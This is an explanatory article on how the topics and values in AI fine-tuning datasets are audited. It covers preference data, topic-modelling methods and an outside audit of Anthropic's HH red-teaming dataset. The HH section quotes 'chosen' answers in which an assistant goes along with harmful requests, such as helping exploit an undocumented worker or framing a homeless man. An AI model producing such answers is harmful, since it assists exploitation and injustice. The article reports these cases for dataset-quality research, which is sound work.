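# Auditing the topics and values in AI fine-tuning datasets

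## How can a fine-tuning dataset carry values that nobody wrote down?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns in two phases. First, developers train it to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of web pages, books and other writing. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the text predictor into an assistant. The examples developers use in post-training make up a fine-tuning dataset. Some are single answers for the model to imitate, and others are pairs of answers with the better one marked. Researchers audit such a dataset to find out which subjects it contains and which answers it favours.

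A fine-tuning dataset can carry values that nobody wrote down because somebody, or some process, has to pick the questions and answers. Those picks affect how the finished assistant talks about abortion, immigration or a failing marriage, even when everyone involved thought they were only making it useful. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveys the public documentation of six model families and argues that the training algorithm matters much less than developers' earlier choices of which objectives to select and what data to collect to represent them. Chalkidis did not train any models to test this claim.

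### From text predictor to assistant

Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example of the difference post-training makes. The prompt is the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has only been pretrained, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has been post-trained, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

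Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each SFT example pairs a prompt with one answer, such as a question about how to sleep better and advice to keep a regular bedtime, avoid late caffeine and darken the room. Training makes the model more likely to produce each answer given its prompt, one word or word fragment at a time. The model learns to imitate whatever the answers contain, including opinions.

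Preference data comes next. Each record has a prompt, two or more answers, and a label for the preferred one. Lambert imagines a user panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One answer is blunt advice to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other is warmer, with reassurance that the panic is normal and a suggestion to do a single run-through and get some rest. If a labeller picks the warmer answer, it is labelled "chosen" and the blunt one "rejected".

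Developers commonly use such pairs to train an assistant in one of two ways. In the first, they train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. They then train the assistant to write answers that score well without drifting too far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the second method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a reward model. DPO trains the assistant directly to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, using a copy of the starting model as the point of comparison.

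Both methods rest on the same formula, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that answer a beats answer b is

σ(score of a − score of b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two scores enters. If both answers share some quality, the label carries no information about whether people like that quality. A good deal of what follows depends on this small fact.

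Lambert also lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method for tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. This method is less relevant to questions that have no correct answer.

### Values, stances and questions of fact

"Value" is a vague word, so auditors use working definitions. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of conversations with Claude, defines a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence an answer to a subjective question. Its example is a student who asks for career advice. Answering means weighing salary, fulfilment and the family's wishes, and whichever consideration appears to shape the answer counts as a value, even if the answer doesn't mention it. The definition concerns the text of answers and doesn't imply that the model cares about anything.

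A stance, which is narrower than a value, is the position an answer takes on a contested topic: support, neutral or oppose. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's leaning on a topic by averaging the probability of each stance in its answers over many prompts. A model that averaged 0.6 for support, 0.3 for neutral and 0.1 for oppose on immigration would lean in favour of it. The stance is towards the topic rather than the wording of the question, so a "yes" to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" counts as opposing immigration.

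One answer might support immigration because employers need workers, and another because refugees need somewhere to live. Both take the same stance but express different values, so a tally of stances can miss a difference that a reader would notice at once.

A question's subject matter is a poor guide to whether it is value-laden. Bhatia and colleagues call a prompt value-laden when answering it requires normative judgement, and factual when recall is enough. "What is the current immigration rate?" is factual although immigration is a heated subject. So is a request to explain the causes of global warming, which they found among prompts that people had written specifically to be about values. Some readers would dispute the explanation, but the request still isn't about what anyone ought to want.

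Value-laden questions are common, though. Huang and colleagues took 700,000 conversations from one week of February 2025 and used a language model to filter out those that rested mainly on facts. About 308,000 remained, or 44%. Human reviewers agreed with the model's sorting in 94% of a sample, so it is usable if slightly imprecise.

### Three places where a value choice gets in

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, break the making of preference data into three steps. A prompt p arrives, often from a person. Something, typically a language model, produces two answers a and b. A labeller, usually a person, gives the verdict y. The probability of any particular record is then

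Pr(p, a, b, y) = Pr(p) × Pr(a, b | p) × Pr(y | a, b, p)

where the upright bar means "given". The equation is a piece of bookkeeping and assumes nothing about the people or models involved. It is useful because each term answers to a different decision, and often to different people.

The prompt distribution, Pr(p), determines which subjects come up and how often. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected a million conversations for *WildChat* by offering free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to share their conversations. The dataset's subjects are whatever those users wanted to talk about. If few of them asked about caring for an elderly parent, the dataset contains little about it, even though nobody decided to leave it out.

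The response distribution, Pr(a, b | p), determines how the available answers differ. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one about healing taking time. If the model that drafts the answers almost never writes the religious reply, labellers never get to choose it, and no amount of labelling will reveal that many of them would have. Movva and colleagues use the term "measurable preferences" for the ways in which a dataset's paired answers differ.

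The label distribution, Pr(y | a, b, p), determines which answer wins, and the expressed preferences are the differences between answers that predict the winner. Often no written rule sets out these preferences. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers, at Anthropic's request, to judge answers for helpfulness and harm, and mostly let them interpret both words for themselves. The resulting standard is a blend of the workers' own standards and exists only in the pattern of the labels.

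The same equation is shorter for SFT data, with one term for the prompt and one for the single answer. SFT data contains no judgment between answers to inspect, so the model is trained directly on whatever the answer favours.

Suppose there are three preference datasets of 1,000 questions each. Datasets A and B contain the same 100 questions about immigration, with the same two answers to each, one in favour and one against. The labellers always picked the answer in favour in A and the answer against in B. Dataset C has 100 extra cooking questions instead of the immigration questions.

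| Dataset | Immigration questions | Chosen answer supports | Chosen answer opposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 0 | none | none |

A topic count gives 10% for A, 10% for B and zero for C. It distinguishes C from the others but not A from B, even though training on A and training on B would push a model in opposite directions. In the equation, A and B have the same prompts and answers and differ only in their labels, while C has different prompts.

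Counting the stances of the chosen answers only partly fixes that. Suppose someone rebuilds A so that both answers in every immigration pair support immigration and differ only in length. The topic count is still 10%, and all 100 chosen answers still support immigration. But training a reward model or using DPO on these pairs would teach almost no preference for that stance, because the rejected answers support immigration just as much. SFT on the same chosen answers would train the model to imitate their support in full. How to read the values in a dataset therefore depends partly on how the developer plans to use it.

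### PALMS: eight topics and eighty answers

In June 2021, two OpenAI researchers tried writing values down to change how GPT-3, then the company's main language model, responded to sensitive questions (Solaiman and Dennison, *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, 2021). The work began because a customer needed the model to behave respectfully, according to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021).

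Solaiman and Dennison drew up a long list of sensitive topics and settled on eight categories: abuse and violence, health, human characteristics and behaviour, injustice and inequality, political opinion, relationships, sexual activity, and terrorism. They wrote a position for each. On health, the model should not diagnose or prescribe, and should oppose unconventional medicine as an alternative to treatment. On human characteristics, it should treat beauty and likeability as subjective. On politics, it should stay nonpartisan unless human rights or the law are at stake.

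Then they wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer them. Seventy questions covered broad subjects such as history, science and government policy. The other ten targeted categories where the model had done badly at first, and the researchers gave the writer an outline of the desired answer for each of those. The whole dataset was about 120 kilobytes, while GPT-3's original training text was nearly five million times larger.

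The test consisted of 40 other questions, five per category. Human raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model had written it. The largest model's average score rose in all eight categories after fine-tuning. Human characteristics rose the most, from 2.55 to 4.35, and health rose from 3.20 to 4.56, but terrorism rose only from 3.26 to 3.47. When asked who the most beautiful person is, the original model said it was an old man who had no wife but many grandchildren. The fine-tuned model said it depends on who you ask.

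Solaiman and Dennison also fine-tuned control models on 100 snippets from books and Wikipedia, which they had picked without regard to stance. The models trained on the 80 answers scored significantly better than these controls too, so good prose alone does not explain the change. General ability did not suffer much, and on most standard tests the largest model stayed within one percentage point of its earlier score. But the ratings measure closeness to positions that the researchers themselves had written, so a higher score shows that the model adopted those positions, not that they were right.

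Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no similar question in the training set. Solaiman and Dennison speculate that the model was extrapolating from text in its first phase of training. If they are right, a dataset can shift answers on subjects it doesn't cover, so training on dataset C could change a model's answers about immigration even though the row for C is empty.

The list of topics was itself a value choice, as Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge. They write that what counts as sensitive is normative, and in explaining their position on injustice they remark that "lack of a position is still a position". OpenAI names US and international human rights law and Western social movements for equality as the main sources. Religious belief and bereavement were on the long list but got no category of their own. A team in Jakarta or Lagos might well have given religion a category and left out beauty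 standards. Weighting the eight categories equally in scoring was also a choice, since it gives a question about likeability the same importance as one about suicide.

The 70 broad questions involve a less visible choice. Solaiman and Dennison published two of them as examples, a technical question about machine learning and "Why doesn't San Francisco build more housing?" But people disagree about housing partly because they want different things from a city. None of the eight positions is about housing, and the writer had no outline to follow. The researchers checked and edited these answers against their positions, but OpenAI's data policy kept the answers private, so outsiders cannot see which view the housing answer favored. Even in a project devoted to stating values openly, the writer worked without an outline on seven-eighths of the examples. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American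 accent* (2022) concludes that the values of the engineers, the writers and the evaluators all need attention. For PALMS, 74% of the evaluators were white and only 8% were over 44.

### The public datasets that auditors keep returning to

A person can read eighty answers in an afternoon. Later datasets contain thousands or millions of examples, and nine public collections come up repeatedly in the research.

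- HH, short for Helpful and Harmless, is Anthropic's 2022 preference dataset. Crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers or, in a separate part, the more harmful one.
- WebGPT Comparisons holds pairs of answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI project that combined internet search with human feedback.
- Alpaca is a synthetic SFT dataset of task-like prompts, meant to teach a model to follow instructions.
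- WildChat is the collection of volunteered ChatGPT conversations. A later release, which *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyses, has the name WildChat-4.8M.
- UltraFeedback is a popular open preference dataset, and Lambert credits it with a breakout role in open preference training.
- PRISM links 8,011 conversations, many on controversial subjects, to the profiles of the 1,500 people who held them and rated the answers, as *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes.
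- Community Alignment is Meta's set of 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries, which Zhang and colleagues built to give labellers more varied answers to choose from.
- LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where users compare answers from anonymous models, and researchers use the votes as preference data.
- Dolci is the post-training data for Olmo 3, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released it along with every other stage of the models' training.

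These collections also include data from one another. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the recipe for one Olmo 3 mix, with 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. WildChat supplies 302,406 of the SFT examples, about one in seven, and 30,248 of the pairs, about one in five. The people who accepted WildChat's offer of a free chatbot therefore helped choose the subjects Olmo 3 trained on.

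## How is the topic coverage of a dataset measured?

An auditor measures topic coverage by sorting a dataset's examples by subject, but there are too many for anyone to read. The sorting methods range from counting words to using a language model to label each example's topic. They all produce a list of topics and each topic's share of the dataset. These shares depend on the auditor's decisions, so two careful audits of the same dataset can produce different results.

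### Counting words

Counting words is the easiest method. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024), an audit of Anthropic's HH dataset, divided each word's frequency in the harmless portion by its frequency in the helpful portion. Words with extreme ratios, such as "oregano" on the helpful side, are clues to what each portion is about. The audit also counted how many prompts in each portion contained each of 50 identity terms, including "Muslim", "American" and "old".

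Anyone can repeat a keyword count and get the same result, but it misses a subject whenever the expected word is absent. "My dad's memory is going and I can't leave him alone" is about elder care but contains neither word. Counts also include false matches, such as "old" in "five-year-old laptop". A count of "Muslim" includes both insults and requests for mosque opening times.

### Grouping by meaning

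Embeddings avoid the vocabulary problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The prompt about the forgetful father should have an embedding close to those of other prompts about dementia, even if they share few words.

The simplest way to group embeddings is k-means clustering. The analyst picks a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the embeddings. It assigns each text to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts' embeddings, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

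K-means assigns every text to a cluster, even if the text fits none of them. Chehbouni and colleagues formed ten clusters from the prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful answers. They named one cluster "Irrelevant". Their examples from it include a question about the noises dinosaurs made and a "Hispanic word of the day" joke, which a reader would not expect from the cluster's name.

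### BERTopic, step by step

Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, put together a longer pipeline that many later audits use. It has four steps.

1. **Embed.** A language model turns each document into an embedding. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* used 768 numbers for each opening prompt.
2. **Reduce the dimensions.** When each text has hundreds of numbers, its nearest and farthest neighbours can be almost equally far away, so "close" stops meaning much. An algorithm called UMAP shortens the lists while trying to keep neighbours together. For PRISM it cut 768 numbers to 20.
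3. **Cluster.** HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, looks for dense regions and leaves texts in sparse regions as outliers. The analyst sets the smallest size a cluster may have instead of choosing the number of clusters.
4. **Name.** BERTopic joins the documents in each cluster into one long text and looks for words that are distinctive of it.

The score for word t in cluster c is

W(t, c) = tf(t, c) × ln(1 + A / tf(t))

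where tf(t, c) is how often the word appears in the cluster, tf(t) is how often it appears in all clusters together, and A is the average number of words per cluster. Suppose A is 10,000. "Oregano" appears 50 times, always in the same cluster, so it scores 50 × ln(201), or about 265. "Want" appears 60 times in that cluster but 3,000 times overall, and scores only about 88. "Oregano" therefore goes into the cluster's name, although "want" is more common there.

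BERTopic's main weakness, which Grootendorst acknowledges, is that it assumes each document has one topic. Someone who asks for help with a CV because their boss bullies them has written about two topics. The keywords can also be redundant, and readers can learn little from them about what people were asking.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how BERTopic handles texts that fit no topic. Chehbouni and colleagues trained separate models on the helpful and harmless portions of HH because, in their experience, BERTopic tends to force documents into clusters. Grootendorst chose HDBSCAN as BERTopic's clustering algorithm partly to prevent this. Whether it happens probably depends on the data and the settings. A drawback of separate models is that someone has to match their two lists of topics by eye.

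General-purpose embeddings can also fail to separate closely related subjects. *PRISM* (2026), a clustering method unrelated to the dataset of that name, tries to fix this by having a large language model judge whether pairs of texts have essentially the same meaning, then adjusting a small embedding model to match those judgments. This may help an auditor distinguish, for example, euthanasia from hospice care.

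### Asking a language model

A language model can also label each example directly. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to sort two open SFT datasets into 12 fixed task categories. In Tulu-3-SFT-Mix, the fine-tuning data for the Tülu 3 models, 36% of examples were mathematics, 25% were information seeking and 15% were coding. Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice together made up about 10%. In SmolTalk, a dataset for small chat models, the same four categories made up about 30%.

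Because the list is fixed, results can be compared across datasets. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used the same approach on preference data in *When Data is the Algorithm*. Information seeking made up between 37% and 51% of each of the four datasets they compared, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning typically made up 2–6% each.

But these categories describe tasks, and an auditor can learn little about values from the task alone. "Information seeking" covers both how volcanoes form and whether vaccines are safe, and "advice seeking" covers both choosing a laptop and leaving a husband. To study values, the auditor needs a list of subjects, and has to consider what that list leaves out.

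The alternative is to let a model propose the topics. Anthropic's Clio system (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) does this to study how people use Claude. One model summarises each conversation, k-means groups embeddings of the summaries, and another model reads a sample from each group and names the group. Clio then arranges the groups into a hierarchy. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) applied a similar method to 135,634 votes from LMArena. GPT-5 mini first wrote a short topic description for each prompt, so that the clusters would reflect what people wanted rather than their wording.

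This approach can find subjects nobody thought to list, but the groups still depend heavily on the instruction given to the summarising model. Asking for the topic of a conversation groups the same conversations differently from asking for the task. Broad levels of the hierarchy can also hide the subject. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat, where one user had asked which everyday concepts are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real" and another had asked how to use less graphics-card capacity while fine-tuning a model. The summary of the first conversation mentioned moral values and rights, but both conversations ended up in the top-level category "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

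### Choices that change the result

Auditors have to decide which unit of text to count, such as an opening prompt or a whole conversation. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* clustered opening prompts, while Bhandarkar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic*, treated each whole conversation as one document. Opening prompts miss any later change of subject, which matters more for datasets with many multi-turn conversations. In SmolTalk, 70% of examples have several turns, compared with 5% in Tulu.

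Counting words gives a third result. If ten of 100 conversations are about coding and run to 2,000 words each, while the other 90 run to 100 words each, coding makes up 10% of the conversations but 69% of the words. SFT trains on answers word by word, so a topic's share of the answer words may be closer to its share of the training. For preference data, counting pairs seems more natural because each pair has one label.

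The number of clusters is also a choice. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations blend into one another instead of forming separate groups, so there is no true number of topics to discover. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised fine-tuning, clustered the same opening messages twice, requiring each cluster to hold at least 1% of the messages at the coarse setting and 0.5% at the fine one. With 10,000 messages, those minimums would be 100 and 50. A tight group of 70 messages about bereavement could then be a topic at the fine setting, but HDBSCAN would have to merge it into a larger cluster or leave it out at the coarse one.

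HDBSCAN leaves some texts out of its topics as outliers. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 70% of prompts fell into 22 topics and 30% were outliers. A topic with 7% of all prompts has 10% of the clustered ones, so an auditor has to specify which total the percentages use. Bhandarkar and colleagues excluded outliers to make their topics more coherent. This is harmless if the outliers are a random mix, but subjects with only a few examples are especially likely to be outliers. An auditor looking for neglected subjects should give the outliers their own row and read a sample of them.

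Bhandarkar and colleagues also removed all non-English text before clustering. Filtering by language can also remove topics. Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude's users discussed elder care at higher rates in Japanese and Chinese conversations.

A person or a model also has to name the topics. For PRISM, GPT-4 Turbo named each cluster from its distinctive phrases and the prompts closest to its centre. For *PRISM-X*, GPT-5.4 worked from ten terms and three messages. Three central messages may represent a small, tight cluster well, but they are a poor guide to the edges of a large one. The wording of the name also matters, since "reproductive rights" and "abortion debate" could both name the same cluster but would leave readers with different impressions.

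Finally, auditors can remove coding and mathematics before measuring coverage. Djuhera and colleagues left a code-only preference dataset out of their comparison of task types because it would have had just one category. In Tulu, mathematics and coding make up 51% of the examples. Without them, the share for editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice doubles from about 10% to about 20%. In SmolTalk, it rises from about 30% to 47%. It seems best to publish both the full and reduced shares, since the full shares describe what the model trains on and the reduced ones describe the part where values are more likely to come up.

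### Checking the labels

When people assign the labels, the usual check is to have a second person label some of the same examples. Raw agreement flatters the labellers if one category is very common, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, a measure of agreement between labels, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Chehbouni and colleagues labelled 400 HH conversations a second time, sorting the answers into acceptable, unhelpful or harmful. Kappa was 0.50, which counts as moderate, but the totals were nearly the same, with 184 unhelpful answers in one round and 183 in the other. With these totals, a kappa of 0.50 implies that the two rounds agreed on roughly 70% of conversations. The disagreements mostly cancelled out, so the overall percentages may be usable even when the label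 on any single conversation is unreliable. These categories were types of answer, but the same thing can happen with topics.

When an algorithm assigns the labels, people can check a sample by hand. Tamkin and colleagues reviewed 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters and found that on average 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. They also checked 200 conversation summaries and judged 96% of them accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary omitted some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. A topic count based on such summaries would slightly overstate how common harmful subjects are.

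Checking a cluster for misplaced examples doesn't reveal examples that belong in it but were put elsewhere. To find those, an auditor needs data whose correct categories are already known. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations from a set list of categories, and Clio put 94% of them in the right one, compared with 5% for random guessing. Conversations written to fit a category are probably easier to classify than real ones, so Clio's accuracy on real conversations is likely to be lower.

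The other basic check is to rerun the analysis. K-means and UMAP both involve random steps, so a topic that appears in one run may not appear in the next. Fixing the random seed makes a result repeatable, but a different seed could still produce different topics. Grootendorst averaged his scores over three runs for each setting. Those scores included topic coherence, which measures how often a topic's keywords occur together, but he warns that it is only an indication of quality. Later research suggests that coherence may not match human judgement for newer topic models. Changing the embedding model is also worth trying. In Grootendorst's tests, an older model, Doc2Vec, did slightly better than newer models on newsgroup posts but much worse on Donald Trump's tweets.

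### Turning shares into numbers

Once every example has a topic, a few formulas summarise the result. If n of the N examples belong to topic i, its topic share is

pᵢ = n / N

Entropy measures how evenly the examples are spread over the topics:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy (H) is easier to interpret when converted into an effective number of topics, exp(H), which is the number of equally common topics that would give the same entropy. For example, a dataset split evenly among five topics has an effective number of five.

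To compare datasets P and Q, an auditor can use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let M be the average of their shares, topic by topic. Then

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)]

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two datasets' topic shares, calculated with natural logarithms, is zero when the shares are identical and ln 2 (about 0.693 nats) when the datasets have no topic in common. Both datasets need the same list of topics, so the shares can't come from separately trained BERTopic models.

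Here is the calculation for two datasets with three topics each.

| | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Topic 3 | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8018 | 2.2 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0549 | 2.9 |
| M | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.9746 | – |

The divergence is 0.9746 − ½ (0.8018 + 1.0549), or about 0.046 nats. That is 7% of the maximum, so by this measure P and Q are fairly similar, even though topic 1 makes up 70% of one and 40% of the other.

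These numbers are easy to overinterpret. The effective number ignores which topic is which, so a dataset with 70% coding and 10% religion scores the same as one with those shares swapped. It also rises if "programming" is split into Python and JavaScript. The divergence depends on the list of topics too. Merging topics 1 and 2 changes the shares to 0.9 and 0.1 for P and 0.8 and 0.2 for Q, which lowers the divergence from 0.046 to 0.010 even though the examples are the same.

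A topic's share of a dataset also doesn't show how many examples cover it. Djuhera and colleagues found that mathematics made up 29% of the preference dataset ORPO and 17% of another, TuluDPO. Models trained on TuluDPO still did better overall on the researchers' mathematics tests, and the researchers suggest that the number and quality of examples may matter more than the share. None of these formulas measures stance either, so the divergence between datasets A and B in the earlier immigration example is zero.

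### GoalCover: coverage of a stated goal

These methods all describe what is in a dataset, but they don't measure whether it is enough. Judging that requires a goal to compare the data with. In April 2026, a Microsoft team published GoalCover, a tool for making this comparison (Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026, *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data*).

In GoalCover, the user starts with a broad aim, such as building a medical question-answering system. A language model asks clarifying questions, such as which specialties to cover, and then splits the aim into separate subgoals. Another model scores every training example against every subgoal and explains each score. The scale runs from 0 (irrelevant or counterproductive) to 1 (directly demonstrates the skill), with written descriptions for 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the average for a subgoal falls below a threshold,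 GoalCover collects the explanations for the low-scoring examples, summarises what is missing and suggests data to add.

To test it, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues deleted examples containing certain keywords and checked whether the score for the matching subgoal fell. They ran six such tests on medical, legal and coding data. They report that scores for the targeted subgoals fell by 25.6% on average, against 2.1% for the others. The six targeted drops in their results table average about 32%, so the 25.6% figure is hard to reproduce, but the targeted subgoal's score fell the most in every test. The test is fairly easy, because deleting every bill that mentions hospitals or Medicare ought to lower a score for healthcare terminology. The researchers acknowledge that real gaps are less clear-cut.

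The legal data show how an average can hide a gap in coverage. Before any deletions, the scores were 0.769 for general summaries, 0.577 for preserving sums of money and 0.232 for healthcare terminology, for an average of 0.526. After the team removed the healthcare bills, the healthcare score dropped by 91% to 0.022. The other two scores barely changed, so the average fell only 13%, to 0.456.

The score for a single subgoal is also an average over every example in the dataset, so a low score can mean that a subject makes up a small share of the dataset rather than that it has too few examples to learn from. A general coding dataset scored 0.090 for machine-learning libraries before any deletions, largely because most coding questions are about something else. Adding thousands of good examples on other subjects would lower that score further without removing any machine-learning examples.

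Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also used the scores to choose training data. They trained Qwen-3-14B, an open model, to summarise financial reports, and had GPT-5 grade the summaries out of 5. Before this training, the model scored 3.21. Training on 9,216 unfiltered examples raised the score to 3.77. Training instead on 4,375 examples that GoalCover had selected, less than half as many, raised it to 4.12. Adding 2,209 synthetic examples aimed at the gaps gave 4.20. These results are encouraging, but the experiment used a single model and task and did not compare GoalCover with an ordinary quality filter, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from matching data to subgoals.

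So far, the tests of GoalCover concern skills such as summarising a bill or using a programming library. The design would also allow a developer to write a subgoal like "responds well to grief in people of different religions" and score the data against it. However, GoalCover can only find gaps in the goals that its user and the questioning model come up with.

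## What did a close audit of Anthropic's HH dataset find?

Chehbouni and colleagues, at McGill University and the Quebec AI institute Mila, read about 4,200 of the answers that Anthropic's HH dataset marks as the more harmless of a pair. They judged only 11.8% of them acceptable. They also counted the dataset's topics, trained models on it, and surveyed the papers that cite it. HH was an obvious candidate for an audit because it had over 1,000 citations and more than 200 models had been trained on it. The researchers believe their audit, published in April 2025 at the computational linguistics conference NAACL, is the first outside audit of any preference dataset.

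### How crowdworkers made the dataset

Bai and colleagues built HH from chats between paid crowdworkers and Anthropic's language models, most of which had 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At each turn the worker wrote a message, saw two answers and picked one, and the chat continued from that answer. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

For the helpful part, workers asked the assistant for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest answer. Their detailed guidance included worked examples and a warning to distrust any web link from the assistant, which often made links up.

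For the harmless part, workers did red teaming (trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour) and then picked the more harmful answer. Their instructions were to get the assistant to say obnoxious, offensive and harmful things, but they decided for themselves what counted as harm.

In the harmless data, workers who were trying to cause trouble picked the answer they thought was worse, and the other answer was labeled "chosen". The label therefore means only that a worker thought that answer was the less bad of the two. Because the chat continued from the worse answer, later turns often began after the assistant had already misbehaved.

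At one stage, about 20 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic selected its regular workers for the quality of their writing, not for how well their labels agreed with others'. When its researchers labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so Cohen's kappa would be about 0.26. Bai and colleagues suspected that these comparisons were unrepresentative, because their preference model also did worse on them than on the full test set.

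### Cooking in one part, crime in the other

The helpful part makes up about 73% of the dataset. Chehbouni and colleagues ran BERTopic on each part separately and found only one shared topic, which was the conversation itself between worker and model, with words such as "human", "assistant" and "help". Other topics in the helpful part included cooking, history and holidays, while those in the harmless part included digital piracy, relationships and alcohol.

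Some of this follows from the instructions, since people trying to provoke a chatbot are unlikely to ask about squash. But it means that much of the dataset's text about alcohol or relationships probably comes from people trying to get a bad answer. Someone who sincerely wants to drink less is asking about a subject that appears in the dataset mainly as a provocation.

K-means clustering sorted the red-teaming prompts into ten groups. Three covered crime (theft, drugs and other illegal acts) and two covered abusive language (racism, and general insults and swearing). The others covered violence, sex, privacy, nasty pranks and prompts that the auditors considered irrelevant. The prompts varied widely in severity, from a question about what the assistant would write if it were eating alphabet soup to questions about violent crimes. HH has no label for severity, so both kinds of prompt carry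 the same weight in training. The workers did record how strongly they preferred one answer to the other, but Bai and colleagues used this only to discard the weakest preferences.

Of the 50 identity terms the auditors counted, "old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpful part, and "Muslim" and "Jewish" in the harmless part. This is probably because asking an offensive question about a minority is an easy way to get an offensive answer. As a result, some groups appear disproportionately in hostile conversations in the training data, and others in requests for ordinary help.

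### Reading the "harmless" answers

The auditors read the chosen answers because counting terms cannot show whether an answer is good. They developed three categories from 400 conversations, then labelled a random tenth of the roughly 42,000 conversations in the harmless part of the dataset. They accepted each worker's idea of what was harmful and checked only whether the assistant had declined to go along with it.

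| Category | What the chosen answer does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Misunderstands, repeats the question, asks for more information or produces nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Goes along with the request, or expresses harmful opinions about a minority | 43.7% |

In one example of an acceptable answer, a user calls old people dirty and a burden to society, and the assistant replies that this sounds a little unfair and offers to talk about it. In an unhelpful example, the user asks for a list of perverse words and the assistant gives a blank template instead. In a harmful example, the user wants to pay an illegal immigrant off the books, and the assistant agrees to help and eventually recommends adverts for slaves on the dark web.

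The answers' lengths are what one would expect if many "harmless" answers were chosen because they said very little. Going by the averages that Chehbouni and colleagues report for the training data, chosen answers in the harmless part are about 39 tokens long (a token is a word or word fragment), while rejected ones are about 50. In the helpful part, chosen answers are longer than rejected ones, at 85 tokens against 77.

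With a sample this large, chance would move the percentages by no more than about 1.5 points. The judgements are less certain. The people who wrote the audit also did the labelling, so they knew its argument, and they labelled most conversations only once. Agreement on the 400 conversations they labelled twice was only moderate (see the previous section). In one of these, the assistant said it would prefer the Black Lives Matter movement to be less confrontational, which one annotator called harmful and another acceptable. The reported totals for the second round also add up to 413 rather than 400, so at least one of them is wrong.

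Labels from outside annotators who didn't know the study's purpose would have been more convincing. Still, the acceptable share in the double-labelled conversations was only about 14% or 15%, depending on the round. Even if the true figure were several points away from 11.8%, acceptable answers would still be a small minority.

BeaverTails, a later collection of more than 300,000 question-and-answer pairs, also has this problem. By its own safety labels, 45% of its preferred answers were harmful. The auditors found a better mix in a small evaluation set with 58 examples about harm, where they judged 62% acceptable and 12% harmful.

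### Why "less harmful" can still be harmful

In one HH conversation, the user claims to be a detective with no leads in a murder case and wants to frame a homeless man who is already in jail. The chosen answer asks whether the detective has any homeless friends to pick from instead. The rejected answer suggests also accusing the man of an earlier killing. Both answers are terrible, but the label makes the chosen one look like a good answer. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice."

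The Bradley–Terry formula cannot correct for this because it uses only the difference between two scores. If a reward model scores the detective's two answers 3 and 1, the predicted probability that the first wins is σ(2), or about 0.88. Scores of −7 and −9 give the same probability, so the label is equally consistent with two good answers and two awful ones.

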